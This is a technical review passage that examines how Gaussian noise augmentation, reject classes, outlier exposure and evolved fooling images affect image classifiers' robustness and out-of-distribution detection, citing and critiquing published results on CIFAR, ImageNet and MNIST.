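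Fog and contrast corruptions act on the coarse structure that the network has learned to rely on. Contrast reduction also makes the whole image fainter. Suppose the pixel values in a photograph have a standard deviation of 0.25 and the corruption shrinks every deviation from the mean to a tenth of its size. The remaining variation contains no noise, but its standard deviation of 0.025 is much smaller than that of noise with σ = 0.1. A network that has learned to treat such faint variation as noise will ignore the object too.

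Low frequency can't fully explain the added errors, because uniform brightening has the lowest possible frequency and does little harm. In CIFAR-10-C, the strongest brightening moves a picture by an average distance of about 13, and the strongest fog by about 10. Yet adding noise to every training image raised the error by only 2.3 points on brightness, about what the same network lost on clean pictures, compared with 17 points on fog. Loss of contrast, which fog also causes, seems a more likely cause than low frequency.

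MNIST-C is an exception. Rusak and colleagues found that noise augmentation at σ = 0.5 cut the error on foggy digits from 50% to 9%. The likely reason is that clipping the noisy pixel values brightens the digits' black background by about 0.2 on average, so the training images already resembled digits in fog.

### Similarity between training and test corruptions

According to Kireev and colleagues, *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* (Mintun et al., 2021) found that the augmentations that help most are those that look similar to the test corruptions. If so, a good score on ImageNet-C may reflect the overlap between training augmentations and test corruptions more than a network's general resistance to corruption.

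Several results above fit the claim. On both datasets, the largest gain outside the noise group was on glass blur, which randomly displaces pixels over short distances and leaves a grainy picture. Training on speckle noise, which is formally unseen because it is one of the spare corruptions, lowered the ResNet50's error by about 27 points on the noise group but by only about 2 on the other twelve corruptions. Augmentations unrelated to noise can also overlap with the test corruptions. Rusak and colleagues note that AugMix excludes several operations to keep training and test separate, but retains posterising, which reduces the number of colour levels and looks much like JPEG compression.

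Removing the noise group from the test is a necessary control, but the remaining corruptions may still resemble noise. There is no agreed threshold for how similar a corruption can be to the training noise before good results on it count as overlap rather than transfer.

A stronger control is to remove augmentations that overlap with the test corruptions from training. Efe and Temizel (2026), in *Robust Logical Anomaly Detection under Capture Shifts via Synthetic Anomalies*, did this for a classifier that inspects products for missing, extra or wrongly combined parts. They randomly darkened each test image, zoomed it out or left it unaltered. Existing detectors that compare a product with normal examples lost 9.7 to 34.1 points of AUROC. The new classifier reached 94.1% on the altered test set with its full training recipe, which included brightness and zoom changes, and 92.5% when trained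 without either.

The control was 1.6 points worse on the altered images, but it was also 1.7 points worse on unaltered images, at 93.2% compared with 94.9%. The test changes lowered the accuracy of both versions by less than a point. The overlapping augmentations therefore improved the classifier in general but had no visible effect on its resistance to those changes. The experiment doesn't involve Gaussian noise, and the changes were again synthetic, but the comparison is a good example for other studies because it reports both versions on both test sets. Researchers studying noise augmentation can't remove the overlapping augmentation, because it is the method under test, so they have to remove the noise from the test set instead.

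Transfer to unseen corruptions is even harder to measure in networks trained on pictures from the web. Kireev and colleagues cite Radford and colleagues (2021), who found that training on a very large set of captioned images improved resistance to common corruptions. That set surely contains foggy, blurred, grainy and heavily compressed photographs. A high score on ImageNet-C may therefore reflect exposure to these corruptions during training, and we can't tell how much from the score alone.

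### Learned noise and stylised photographs

If Gaussian noise gives some transfer, a worse kind of noise might give more. Rusak and colleagues tested this with adversarial noise training, in which a second network learns what noise to add:

1. A small generator network receives a random number for each pixel and colour and turns it into a noise value. It processes every pixel separately, so the noise has no spatial pattern.
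2. Software scales the noise to a fixed total length and adds it to the photographs. On ImageNet the length is 135, the average size of Gaussian noise at σ = 0.5 after clipping.
3. The generator trains to raise the classifier's loss, and the classifier trains to lower it.
4. Half of each batch stays clean. The current generator supplies noise for 30% of the images and saved earlier versions supply it for 20%, so that the classifier does not forget how to handle older noise.
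5. At regular intervals a new generator starts from scratch, in case the old one is stuck on a weak kind of noise.

The learned noise was much more harmful than Gaussian noise. For an ordinary ResNet50, a median length of 16 was enough to cause an error, compared with 39 for Gaussian noise. Training against the learned noise raised the median length of Gaussian noise needed for an error to 137, whereas training on Gaussian noise itself raised it only to 75.

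Little of this gain carried over to the other corruptions. On the twelve without noise, the error was 52.3% after adversarial noise training and 52.9% after the much simpler training with Gaussian noise at σ = 0.5. On DenseNet121, adversarial noise training lowered the error on these corruptions by 2.8 points, about half as much as on ResNet50.

Rusak and colleagues also let the generator produce noise with patterns up to three pixels wide. The error on snow was about three points lower than without patterns, which they attribute to the noise looking like snow. This is another case that fits the claim of Mintun and colleagues. However, the overall error excluding the noise group was 53.0%, no better than with plain Gaussian noise.

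Combining noise with a different augmentation achieved more. Stylised photographs keep the shapes in a picture but replace its textures with those of another image, so a network that trains on them has to rely more on shape. The errors on the twelve corruptions without noise were:

| ResNet50 training | Error without the noise group (%) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 57.7 |
| Stylised photographs | 53.4 |
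| Gaussian noise, σ = 0.5 | 52.9 |
| Gaussian noise and stylised photographs | 49.5 (calculated) |
| Patterned learned noise and stylised photographs | 49.4 |
| AugMix | 49.6 |

Adding stylised photographs to Gaussian noise lowers the error by about another three points, mainly on the corruptions where noise does worst. The error falls from 56% to 43% on fog and from 61% to 47% on contrast. When stylised photographs are included, learned noise is no better than Gaussian noise on these corruptions. AugMix transfers about as well without any noise, and its clean test error is lower than the ordinary network's (22.5% against 23.9%). Combining learned noise with stylised photographs raises the clean test error to 25.9%.

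### Beyond synthetic corruptions

ImageNet-C contains only corruptions that software can simulate, and gains on it may not extend to other changes. Kireev and colleagues tested their ImageNet-100 networks on three datasets with other kinds of changes. ImageNet-A consists of real photographs that are hard to classify, for example because of odd backgrounds or hidden objects. ImageNet-R shows objects as paintings, sculptures or embroidery, and the third dataset consists of stylised photographs.

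| Error on ImageNet-100 classes (%) | Ordinary training | All images noisy | Half the images noisy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A | 94.1 | 94.2 | 94.3 |
| ImageNet-R | 66.8 | 68.8 | 67.4 |
| Stylised photographs | 83.4 | 82.9 | 81.1 |

Noise augmentation made no useful difference on the first two tests and helped a little on the third, where textures are unreliable. The value of σ was chosen for ImageNet-C rather than for these tests, and a different value might have done slightly better. Still, adding noise to half the training images had cut the average error on corrupted ImageNet-100 pictures by 7.7 points, and none of that gain appeared on photographs with unusual content.

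## Experiments with a noise class

As early as 1993, Bromley and Denker trained a handwritten-digit network on "rubbish" images that showed nothing, as well as on digits, to improve its ability to reject inputs. Later experiments differ in which unknown images, usually called outliers, they add to the training set, and in what output they train the network to give for them. A noise class uses static as the outliers and an extra output as the target. Much of the evidence on noise classes is indirect, because many experiments with an extra output trained it on altered photographs, and many experiments with static instead trained the network to give every class equal probability.

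### The cost to known images

Hebbalaguppe, Ghosal and colleagues (2022), in *A Novel Data Augmentation Technique for Out-of-Distribution Sample Detection using Compounded Corruptions*, trained a reject class on pictures made from the known ones. Their method, CnC, has four steps:

1. Take two training photographs of different classes, such as a cat and a dog.
2. Replace a rectangle of random size in one with the same region of the other.
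3. Apply a corruption such as noise, fog or blur, chosen at random along with its strength.
4. Label the result K+1, and train on equal numbers of these pictures and ordinary photographs.

The finished network refuses an image if the reject output exceeds a threshold. Otherwise it returns the highest of the K real classes.

Hebbalaguppe and colleagues say that the extra class does not increase the number of known images wrongly refused. Of 10,000 test photographs from CIFAR-100, the CnC network refused 486 and an ordinary network with a threshold on its softmax confidence refused 646. But they choose the threshold so that the network accepts 95% of known images, and any classifier, good or bad, then refuses about 500. The 486 therefore reflects the threshold, and the 646 suggests only that the ordinary network's threshold was slightly stricter. The comparison is informative only for the unknown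 images, 10,000 photographs of house numbers from SVHN. The CnC network accepted 151 of them and the ordinary network accepted 7,732.

Clean test error is a better measure of the harm, and three experiments with a uniform target also report it. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, 2018) used a large, miscellaneous collection of web photographs as outliers. *Training Confidence-calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2017) used SVHN as outliers for CIFAR-10 and vice versa. *Deep Metric Learning-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Synthetic Outlier Exposure* (Wahd, 2024) made outliers by requesting two classes at once from a diffusion model, a kind of image generator, so a picture might be half aeroplane and half car.

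| Source | Target for outliers | Outliers | Known images | Clean test error, without → with outliers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hebbalaguppe and colleagues | Reject class | Corrupted blends | CIFAR-10 | 4.7 → 5.3 |
| | Reject class | Corrupted blends | CIFAR-100 | 22.2 → 23.2 |
| | Reject class | Corrupted blends | Tiny ImageNet | 43.0 → 39.5 |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Uniform | Web photographs, fine-tuning | CIFAR-10 | 5.2 → 5.3 |
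| | Uniform | Web photographs, from scratch | CIFAR-10 | 5.2 → 4.3 |
| Lee and colleagues | Uniform | House numbers | CIFAR-10 | 19.9 → 19.4 |
| | Uniform | CIFAR-10 photographs | SVHN | 6.2 → 5.8 |
| Wahd | Uniform | Generated blends | CIFAR-10 | 3.0 → 3.5 |

Accuracy changes in both directions, mostly by less than one point. With 10,000 test images, chance could explain several of these changes. Wahd's increase is probably real, because accuracy rose by 0.4 to 0.6 points with five of the six loss functions in the experiment, and by 4.5 points with the sixth, which started from an unusually poor baseline. The drops in accuracy are small partly because Hendrycks and colleagues chose the weight of the outlier loss so that accuracy would barely change.

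A network can get worse in other ways even when its clean error barely changes. At a strict threshold that accepted only one unknown image in a thousand, Bisgin and colleagues found that the network with a garbage class accepted and correctly labelled far fewer dogs than the ordinary one. The errors in the table were also all measured on clean photographs, so they don't show how a noise class affects error on noisy test images, or what happens when it is combined with noise augmentation.

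Another experiment by Hebbalaguppe and colleagues hints at how a reject class affects altered pictures of known classes. They trained a network on CIFAR-10, which includes dogs and horses, and tested it on the dogs and horses in PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. At a threshold meant to accept 95% of CIFAR-10 photographs, the CnC network rejected 78.5% of the dogs and 73.3% of the horses, while an ordinary network rejected 37.7% and 24.1%. Hebbalaguppe and colleagues count all these rejections as successes because they want the network to detect changes in appearance, but the reject class made the classifier much worse for a user who wants a painted dog labelled "dog".

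A classifier with a noise class would probably mislabel grainy photographs of known classes as noise more often than paintings and cartoons, which look nothing like noise.

### Static and photographs as outliers

Hein and colleagues' method CEDA trains a network with a penalty for high confidence on noise images, for example images with each pixel value drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. According to *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), CEDA needs many samples to enforce low confidence everywhere outside the known data. Hein and colleagues' second method, ACET, is intended to make each sample more effective. It searches the neighbourhood of each noise image for the point where the network is most confident, and penalises the confidence there.

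Lee and colleagues illustrate the problem of coverage with two classes of points in a plane. They scattered 100 outliers over a 100-unit square and trained a small network to assign them equal probability of belonging to each class. The network stayed overconfident in some places near the known points. When they instead drew the 100 outliers from a 40-unit square around the known points, the network was confident only where the known points lay and unsure in the rest of the large square.

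The large square has 6.25 times the area of the small one, so it would need 625 outliers for the same density. Each further dimension multiplies the number needed by 2.5. For the 3,072 values of a CIFAR photograph, the factor is $2.5^{3072}$, a number with more than 1,200 digits. Noise images can't cover a space that large, so they can help only if the network generalises from them to quite different inputs.

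Lee and colleagues trained classifiers on SVHN house numbers, each with one of four kinds of outlier: Gaussian noise, CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet (small photographs of 200 kinds of object) or LSUN (photographs of scenes). They then tested how well each classifier distinguished house numbers from CIFAR-10 photographs. They conclude that realistic images make better outliers than Gaussian noise, though they show the result only as curves. The classifier trained with CIFAR-10 outliers had an unfair advantage because its outliers came from the same collection as the test images, so the useful comparison is between noise and the other two sets of photographs.

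Training with realistic outliers did not always teach a classifier to detect other kinds of unknown image. The SVHN classifier detected every other kind almost perfectly when CIFAR-10 photographs served as outliers, but the CIFAR-10 classifier, trained with house numbers as outliers, learned to detect only house numbers. The table gives the results of Lee and colleagues, converted to false positive rates at 95% acceptance.

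| Unknown test images | SVHN classifier, CIFAR-10 outliers: before → after (%) | CIFAR-10 classifier, SVHN outliers: before → after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Same kind as the outliers | 52.6 → 0.1 | 86.3 → 0.2 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 51.0 → 0.0 | 86.4 → 90.1 |
| LSUN | 53.7 → 0.0 | 86.0 → 89.5 |
| Gaussian noise | 43.9 → 0.0 | 97.2 → 96.7 |

Although the house numbers are real photographs, in this experiment they worked no better than one would expect of noise images. A network can presumably distinguish them from CIFAR-10 photographs by a superficial feature that other unknown images lack. The same probably happens with noise images, which are even easier to distinguish.

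Hendrycks and colleagues support this explanation. They distorted images with noise and trained the network to give uniform predictions on them. The network quickly memorised the statistical pattern of the noise and detected new kinds of unknown image no better than before. They also report that known photographs with added Gaussian noise do not teach a network to recognise other unknown images when the known data are complex. They give no figures for either attempt. Their second claim is limited to complex data, so noise might still work on simpler images such as digits.

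A network trained with photographs as outliers does learn to detect noise. Hendrycks and colleagues tested five classifiers on Gaussian noise and several other kinds of unknown image, none of which they had used as outliers in training.

| Known images | AUROC on Gaussian noise, ordinary → with photographs as outliers (%) | Average AUROC on all unknown test sets (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 98.2 → 100.0 | 98.0 → 100.0 |
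| CIFAR-10 | 94.7 → 99.6 | 89.3 → 97.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | 64.7 → 95.7 | 73.1 → 87.9 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 33.7 → 76.5 | 64.9 → 92.2 |
| Places365 (scenes) | 72.2 → 93.5 | 66.5 → 90.6 |

The ordinary Tiny ImageNet classifier scored 33.7%, meaning it was usually more confident about Gaussian noise than about real photographs. Training with photographs as outliers raised the score to 76.5%. It reached 97.1% when Hendrycks and colleagues scored each image by how far the class probabilities were from uniform, instead of by the largest probability. They had used uniform noise, among other images, to choose the weight of the outlier loss, so noise was not completely new to the procedure. Still, training with photographs transferred strongly to noise, and they saw no transfer in the other direction. This is a serious argument against filling a reject class with noise if photographs are available.

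Training outliers also have to be varied. Hendrycks and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 classifier with outliers from 10, 30 or 50 classes of CIFAR-100. The area under the precision-recall curve, where higher means better detection, was 78.5%, 85.1% and 85.3% respectively. The number of images mattered less, and 50,000 web photographs worked nearly as well as the full collection of 80 million. Noise images lack the necessary variety. No two are alike, but their differences don't help a classifier recognise anything other than noise.

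Even varied photographs don't help much with unknown images that closely resemble known ones. Using web photographs as outliers raised a CIFAR-100 classifier's AUROC on CIFAR-10 only from 75.4% to 75.7%. Similarly, Wahd's generated blends raised a CIFAR-10 classifier's AUROC on Gaussian noise from 83.7% to 97.6%, but on CIFAR-100 only from 91.3% to 91.9%.

Wahd's results also suggest that detecting Gaussian noise may not require training on outliers. Five of the networks used a different loss function, which compares the direction of an image's internal features with the direction typical of each class and ignores their length. Trained without outliers, all five had an AUROC of at least 99.9% on Gaussian noise. However, the change lowered AUROC on CIFAR-100, to between 84.4% and 88.5%, and on some other photographs. If Gaussian noise is the only concern, changing the loss may be simpler than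 adding a noise class.

### Outliers from a generator

Lee and colleagues wanted outliers close to the known data without having to collect any. They trained a generator for this, alongside the classifier:

1. The generator turns random numbers into images.
2. A second network, the discriminator, learns to tell these images from known ones. The generator gets credit for fooling it, which keeps its images close to the known data.
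3. The generator also gets credit when the classifier's probabilities for its images are nearly uniform, which pushes the images away from the known classes.
4. The classifier trains on the known images as usual and towards a uniform target on the generated ones.

Their measure of the distance from uniform is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. For $K$ classes with probabilities $y_c$ it is

$$-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{c=1}^{K}\log y_c - \log K$$

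This divergence equals the cross-entropy with a uniform target, minus a constant, so the two losses are equivalent for the classifier. In the earlier example with three classes, the divergence is 1.74 − 1.10 = 0.64.

This method lowered the false positive rate on LSUN photographs from 53.7% to 1.1% for an SVHN classifier and from 86.0% to 60.9% for a CIFAR-10 classifier. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that Lee and colleagues tuned a new network for each kind of unknown test image, which is impossible for a user who does not know what images to expect. When Hendrycks and colleagues reran the code with a single network for all the tests, the average AUROC for CIFAR-10 rose only from 88.1% to 89.6%. Fine-tuning the same network on web photographs raised it to 97.2%. For CIFAR-100, the three figures were 67.2%, 69.3% and 77.9%.

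Generated images can also go into a reject class. Wahd describes a method by Vernekar and colleagues that uses a different generator, a variational autoencoder, to make two kinds of outlier for class K+1. One kind lies just outside the range of plausible known images, and the other within that range but near its edge. The method follows from their theoretical argument that a reject class works well if its training images surround the known data.

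### Corrupted photographs in a reject class

Hebbalaguppe and colleagues compared CnC with a dozen other ways of filling class K+1. One was to add Gaussian noise to the CIFAR-10 training photographs. The pictures still show objects, so this is not quite a noise class, but they reported figures for it, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues gave none. The table includes some of their results, averaged over six sets of unknown images (cropped and resized versions of Tiny ImageNet and LSUN, plus the scene dataset iSUN and SVHN).

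| Training images in the reject class | False positive rate at 95% acceptance (%) | AUROC (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No reject class (softmax confidence) | 43.9 | 93.5 |
| Photographs with a random rectangle erased | 58.1 | 68.1 |
| Photographs with Gaussian noise | 28.5 | 93.2 |
| Photographs altered with AugMix | 18.7 | 94.6 |
| Blends of two photographs (CutMix) | 16.8 | 92.7 |
| Photographs with many kinds of corruption | 2.0 | 99.4 |
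| Blends with corruption (CnC) | 1.6 | 99.5 |

Training with Gaussian noise reduced the false positive rate by 15 points but left AUROC slightly below the ordinary network's. The new classifier must therefore have been better at lenient thresholds, such as 95% acceptance, and worse at some stricter ones. Judged by AUROC, the result would support the view of Hendrycks and colleagues that training on noisy photographs does not help a classifier recognize other unknown images.

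Nearly all of CnC's advantage over Gaussian noise comes from using many kinds of corruption, since corruption without blending did almost as well as the full method. The 0.4-point gap between the two is smaller than the standard deviation of CnC's runs.

In a separate test, Hebbalaguppe and colleagues compared filling the reject class with Gaussian noise and with speckle noise, which is stronger in bright areas and leaves black areas unchanged. Averaged over the six sets, the false positive rate was about 23% for Gaussian noise and 6% for speckle. (The 23% does not match the 28.5% in the table, and two of the six sets have identical speckle results on all three measures, so there may be a copying error.) They attribute the difference to diversity, which they measured as 2.16 for the speckled pictures and 1.71 for the Gaussian ones, but two kinds of noise are weak evidence for this. Another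 possible reason is that speckle leaves parts of a photograph unchanged, so the network can't rely on grain in a dark or smooth corner and has to draw a tighter boundary around clean photographs.

Hebbalaguppe and colleagues also give a geometric argument for CnC. The reject images should lie densely around each known class, to hold the boundary close to it, and thinly in the gaps between classes. They tested this on two crescent-shaped classes of points in a plane by measuring the area that a network assigned to a known class even though it contained no training points from those classes. Corruption again accounted for nearly all of the reduction in this area, which was 5.65 after ordinary training, 8.20 with blends in the reject class, 0.40 with corrupted points and 0.37 with corrupted blends.

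### Why the corrupted pictures work

Hebbalaguppe and colleagues also tested how the size of the pasted rectangle affects CnC. Normally, the rectangle can cover any share of the picture, from nothing to all of it. At either extreme, the result is a nearly intact photograph of one known class with a corruption applied. When they restricted the share to between 10% and 90%, which excludes these pictures, the false positive rate rose from 0.2% to 15.9%. With shares between 40% and 60%, it was 22.2%.

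The method therefore seems to depend on labelling corrupted but still recognisable pictures of cats and dogs as unknown. Noise augmentation labels such pictures "cat" or "dog", so it conflicts with CnC even when the corruption is mild.

This also affects how to interpret CnC's detection scores. A network that learns to accept only images that look exactly like clean CIFAR photographs will reject most other images, whatever they show. Cropping and resizing change an image's fine texture, so such a network could do well on the standard test sets even if it can't distinguish familiar objects from unfamiliar ones. The rejection of the PACS dogs fits this explanation. Hebbalaguppe and colleagues also report that a CnC network trained on cats, among other classes, rejected web images of a cougar, a tiger and a lioness, with reject outputs of 0.88 to 1.00. But if the network rejects most dogs from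 another collection, its rejection of a tiger is weak evidence that it can distinguish a tiger from a cat.

CnC did much worse on harder tests. With CIFAR-100 as the known data, its average false positive rate was 2.9% on the standard sets but 55.8% on ImageNet-O, which contains photographs selected because they cause networks to make mistakes. An ordinary network's rate on ImageNet-O was 83.7%. A version of CnC trained with only three corruptions accepted 72.2% of Tiny ImageNet pictures with other corruptions, not much better than the ordinary network's 79.5%. The method still helps in both cases, but the size of the improvement can't be reliably predicted from its near-perfect results on the standard sets.

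### Reject class or uniform target in practice

According to Hendrycks and colleagues, classifiers with a reject class detected unknown images less well than classifiers with a uniform target, even when both trained on outliers. They report no figures for the reject class. Hebbalaguppe and colleagues hold the opposite view. Their main illustration is a plot of internal features in which house numbers are more clearly separated from CIFAR-10 photographs when the network has a reject class. But that network had trained on house numbers as its reject class, whereas the network without a reject class had used them only to adjust a single setting. The plot would therefore look much the same even if the two targets were equally good.

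Their benchmark results also don't separate the effect of the target from the effect of the outliers. On CIFAR-100, with the same type of network, the false positive rate was 52.7% for a uniform target with web photographs and 2.4% for CnC. The gap between methods can also depend heavily on the known data. ATOM, which also has a reject class but fills it with the most informative real photographs, had a false positive rate of 1.7% on CIFAR-10, practically the same as CnC's. On CIFAR-100 its rate was 32.3%, compared with 2.9% for CnC on the same network.

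These figures show that natural images do not always make better outliers than synthetic ones. On the standard test sets, corrupted photographs did at least as well as real photographs of other things, though perhaps for the superficial reason above. However, Gaussian noise alone, whether used as static or added to photographs, is a poor source of outliers for classifiers of colour photographs. Bitterwolf and colleagues likewise got poor results from a discriminator trained to separate known images from uniform noise.

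### Two hundred noise images and a separate detector

The best result for noise images comes from an experiment that did not change the classifier at all. Oberdiek, Rottmann and Gottschalk (2018), in *Classification Uncertainty of Deep Neural Networks Based on Gradient Information*, trained a network on 60,000 handwritten digits and then a separate detector to judge whether each of its answers was right. The detector does not receive the image. It receives measurements of how the network reacts to it:

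1. The network classifies the image.
2. Software treats the predicted class as correct and calculates the gradient, which gives the change to each weight that training on this image would call for.
3. For each layer, it summarises the gradient by quantities such as its length, minimum and maximum. A large gradient means that the network would have to relearn a lot if its answer were true.
4. The detector, a small network with 15 hidden units, combines these summaries with a measure of how evenly the class probabilities are spread, and outputs "correct" or "incorrect".

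Oberdiek and colleagues first trained the detector on a separate set of 20,000 digits, then added 200 images of uniform noise labelled "incorrect". The table gives AUROC for separating correctly classified digits from several kinds of unknown image.

| Unknown images | Softmax confidence (%) | Detector trained on digits (%) | Detector trained on digits and 200 noise images (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
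| Handwritten characters (Omniglot) | 97.8 | 94.4 | 97.3 |
| Printed letters (notMNIST) | 95.2 | 85.9 | 93.2 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs, in grey | 99.0 | 81.2 | 96.3 |
| Gaussian noise | 94.5 | 56.1 | 98.4 |
| Uniform noise | 93.9 | 86.8 | 94.2 |
| All of these | 95.8 | 80.6 | 95.5 |

Here, training with noise did help with real objects, raising the AUROC on photographs by 15 points. Several differences may explain the apparent conflict with the results for CIFAR classifiers. The detector received only the summaries, so it could not learn what static looks like, and static and photographs may well produce similar summaries in a network trained only on digits. The detector also had few examples of wrong answers before, because a good digit classifier makes few mistakes, so 200 more could make a large difference. Digits are also simple images, and Hendrycks and colleagues limited their negative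 finding to complex ones.

The improvement is less impressive compared with the softmax results. A threshold on softmax confidence, which needs no detector or noise images, was better than the noise-trained detector on every kind of unknown image except noise. The 200 noise images mostly made up for the weakness of a detector that had been much worse than this simple method. The detector did better than the threshold overall only when Oberdiek and colleagues also added 200 photographs to the training set, which raised its AUROC on all unknown images to 96.4%. Adding 200 images of handwritten characters raised it to 96.6%, but by then the training set included examples of two of the three kinds of real unknown image in the test.

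The choice of noise mattered here too. Oberdiek and colleagues found that Gaussian noise images helped less than uniform ones and made the detector worse at spotting misclassified digits. Uniform noise raised the AUROC for spotting these digits from 94.6% to 96.5%, still below the 97.8% achieved with softmax confidence. Training the detector on noise does not change the digit classifier's error on clean or noisy test images, because the classifier's weights and K outputs stay the same.

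## Tests with images optimised to fool the classifier

The experiments so far used fixed test sets, which researchers assembled without looking at how a particular network would respond. These sets measure how often a classifier accepts typical unknown images. An optimiser instead starts from some image and keeps changing it to raise the network's probability for a real class, until the network confidently accepts an image in which people recognise nothing. The two tests can give opposite results. If a classifier accepts one noise image in a million, a test with 10,000 noise images has a 99% chance of finding no failures, but an optimiser can search directly for an image that the classifier accepts.

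Finding a meaningless image that the network assigns to an object class proves that the network can be fooled, but failing to find one may only mean that the search was weak. Someone has to judge whether the optimised image is meaningless, because optimising for "strawberry" sometimes produces an image that resembles a strawberry.

### An extra class for fooling images

In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) generated images with an evolutionary algorithm, which makes random changes to a collection of images and keeps the highest-scoring image for each class. In one version, every pixel changed independently, so the images looked like static. In the other, a small network computed each pixel's colour from its position, which produced regular patterns such as stripes and repeated shapes. Within 200 generations, an MNIST network with a clean test error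 of 0.94% gave both kinds of image a median confidence of 99.99%.

On ImageNet, the patterned images fooled the network much more effectively than the static-like ones, so a test using only static would have made the network look much safer than it was. After 20,000 generations, the static-like images had a median confidence of only 21.6%, although they reached at least 99% for 45 of the 1,000 classes. The patterned images reached a median of 88.1% in 5,000 generations, about the same as the network's 86.7% on real photographs that it labelled correctly.

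Nguyen and colleagues then tried to cure the problem with a reject class, using patterned images:

1. Train a network on the real classes and evolve images that fool it.
2. Put a sample of these images in an extra class and train a new network on the enlarged dataset.
3. Evolve new images against the new network.
4. If they still fool it, add some of them to the extra class and repeat.

The samples came from the first and last generations of each search. For MNIST, the eleventh class started with 6,000 images, about as many as each digit has, and gained 1,000 with each further retraining. The table shows six of the fifteen networks.

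| Network | Images in the eleventh class | Share of training set (%) | Error on MNIST digits (%) | Median confidence on new fooling images (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.94 | 99.99 |
| 2 | 6,000 | 9 | 0.87 | 97.42 |
| 4 | 8,000 | 12 | 0.83 | 72.52 |
| 7 | 11,000 | 15 | 0.98 | 76.13 |
| 8 | 12,000 | 17 | 1.01 | 99.96 |
| 15 | 19,000 | 24 | 0.95 | 99.15 |

The fourth and seventh networks were somewhat harder to fool, but each time the next network was back above 97%. After fourteen retrainings, with about a quarter of the training set in the eleventh class, the search still found images that the network accepted with almost complete certainty. The extra class gave no lasting protection, though it did not visibly harm digit recognition.

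Retraining worked much better on ImageNet. Nguyen and colleagues added a 1,001st class with 9,000 fooling images, about seven times as many as a typical real class has. The median confidence on newly evolved images fell from 88.1% to 11.7%, while the error on the original validation photographs stayed at 42.6%. Without so many fooling images, retraining did not prevent fooling. The class weights that Bisgin and colleagues use could therefore weaken this defence, because they make every class count equally and would cancel much of the extra emphasis on fooling images.

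Nguyen and colleagues suspect that the results differed between the datasets because patterned images are easier to tell from photographs than from handwritten digits. The evolved images support this to some extent. Those the MNIST network classified as a 1 tended to contain vertical bars, and those it classified as a 2 tended to have a horizontal bar in the lower half. But the two experiments also used different networks and different shares of fooling images, and the researchers did not vary these factors separately.

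They also tested the retrained ImageNet network on 70 images from PicBreeder, a website where people breed pictures by selecting the ones they like. PicBreeder generates pictures from pixel positions, as the method for making the fooling images does, but the network had seen none like them in training. It put 45 of the 70 in the extra class, so it had learned features common to images made by this method. This helps to explain why new fooling images were harder to find. However, people can recognise objects in the PicBreeder pictures, and the original network's top prediction was often related to the name the breeder had chosen. The retrained network had evidently learned to assign pictures to the extra class by their style, whether or not they showed a recognisable object.

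The ImageNet result also comes from a single retraining and one kind of search. Nguyen and colleagues reached 99.99% confidence on the original network by following its gradient, the direction in which pixel changes raise a class's probability fastest, but they report no such attack on the retrained network. The static-like images had already shown that relying on one weak search can be misleading, so a different optimiser might exceed 11.7%.

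### One step away from Gaussian noise

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) trained a network on Gaussian noise. They first tested ordinary networks on noise images, using 10,000 with σ = 1 for MNIST, and counted an error whenever a network gave any class a probability above 0.5. An ordinary network with a softmax output made an error on 98.35% of the images, with an average confidence of 92.8% in those errors. When the network made a separate yes-or-no decision for each digit, the error rate was 68%. A convolutional network for CIFAR-10 got 93.4% of 1,000 noise images wrong.

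This noise is so strong that, without clipping, about two thirds of the values would lie outside the range from 0 to 1. Goodfellow and colleagues do not mention clipping. The high confidence is therefore partly the behaviour that the ReLU theorem describes for inputs far from the data, and not only a response to valid images.

Training on such noise reduced the error rate on it to zero without making the network worse at classifying clean digits. But a single small change to the pixels, in the direction given by the gradient, produced noise images that fooled the trained network. Goodfellow and colleagues do not say how often this worked. On the ordinary CIFAR-10 network, one step aimed at a chosen class succeeded 75.3% of the time on average, with rates ranging from 24.7% for aeroplanes to 100% for frogs and trucks.

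It is unclear whether the trained network had an extra class. Goodfellow and colleagues call adding a class for such inputs the traditional approach, and say that a network with only real classes should ideally give all of them nearly equal probabilities. Either method could have produced the count of zero errors. If they used an extra class, they must have left it out of the count, because otherwise every input confidently assigned to it would have been an error. The test is also lenient, because a network passes even if it gives "5" a probability of 49% on static.

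A linear example shows why one step can undo training on thousands of noise images. Suppose a logit is the weighted sum of $n$ pixel values, and every weight has size $m$. Over noise images with standard deviation σ, the logit varies with a standard deviation of

$$\sigma m\sqrt{n}$$

because the contributions of different pixels mostly cancel. If an optimiser changes every pixel by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight, nothing cancels and the logit moves by

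$$\epsilon m n$$

For MNIST, $n$ is 784. With σ = 1 and ε = 0.25, the logit has a standard deviation of $28m$ under random noise, and the step moves it by $196m$, which is seven standard deviations. Random noise practically never produces a value that extreme, so training on random noise provides no examples of it.

The same argument applies to noise augmentation. Goodfellow and colleagues trained one network on digits with a fixed amount randomly added to or subtracted from each pixel, and another on digits with uniform noise. On digits altered by one gradient step, these networks had error rates of 86.2% and 90.4%, compared with 89.4% for an ordinary network. Training on the altered digits reduced the error to 17.9%. Ford and colleagues did find that noise augmentation moves the nearest misclassified image farther from a photograph, but the distances in their examples were a few tenths,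 whereas a change of 0.25 in each of 784 pixels has length 7.

The success rate of an attack on noise images depends heavily on how success is defined. *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay* (Galloway, Tanay and Taylor, 2018) repeated the one-step test on CIFAR-10, starting from uniform noise, and counted an attack as successful if the target class had the highest probability. By that criterion, the success rate against a small network trained with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, was near its maximum when each pixel changed by 16 out of 255. With the threshold of 0.5 that Goodfellow and colleagues used, the success rate at the same strength was zero.

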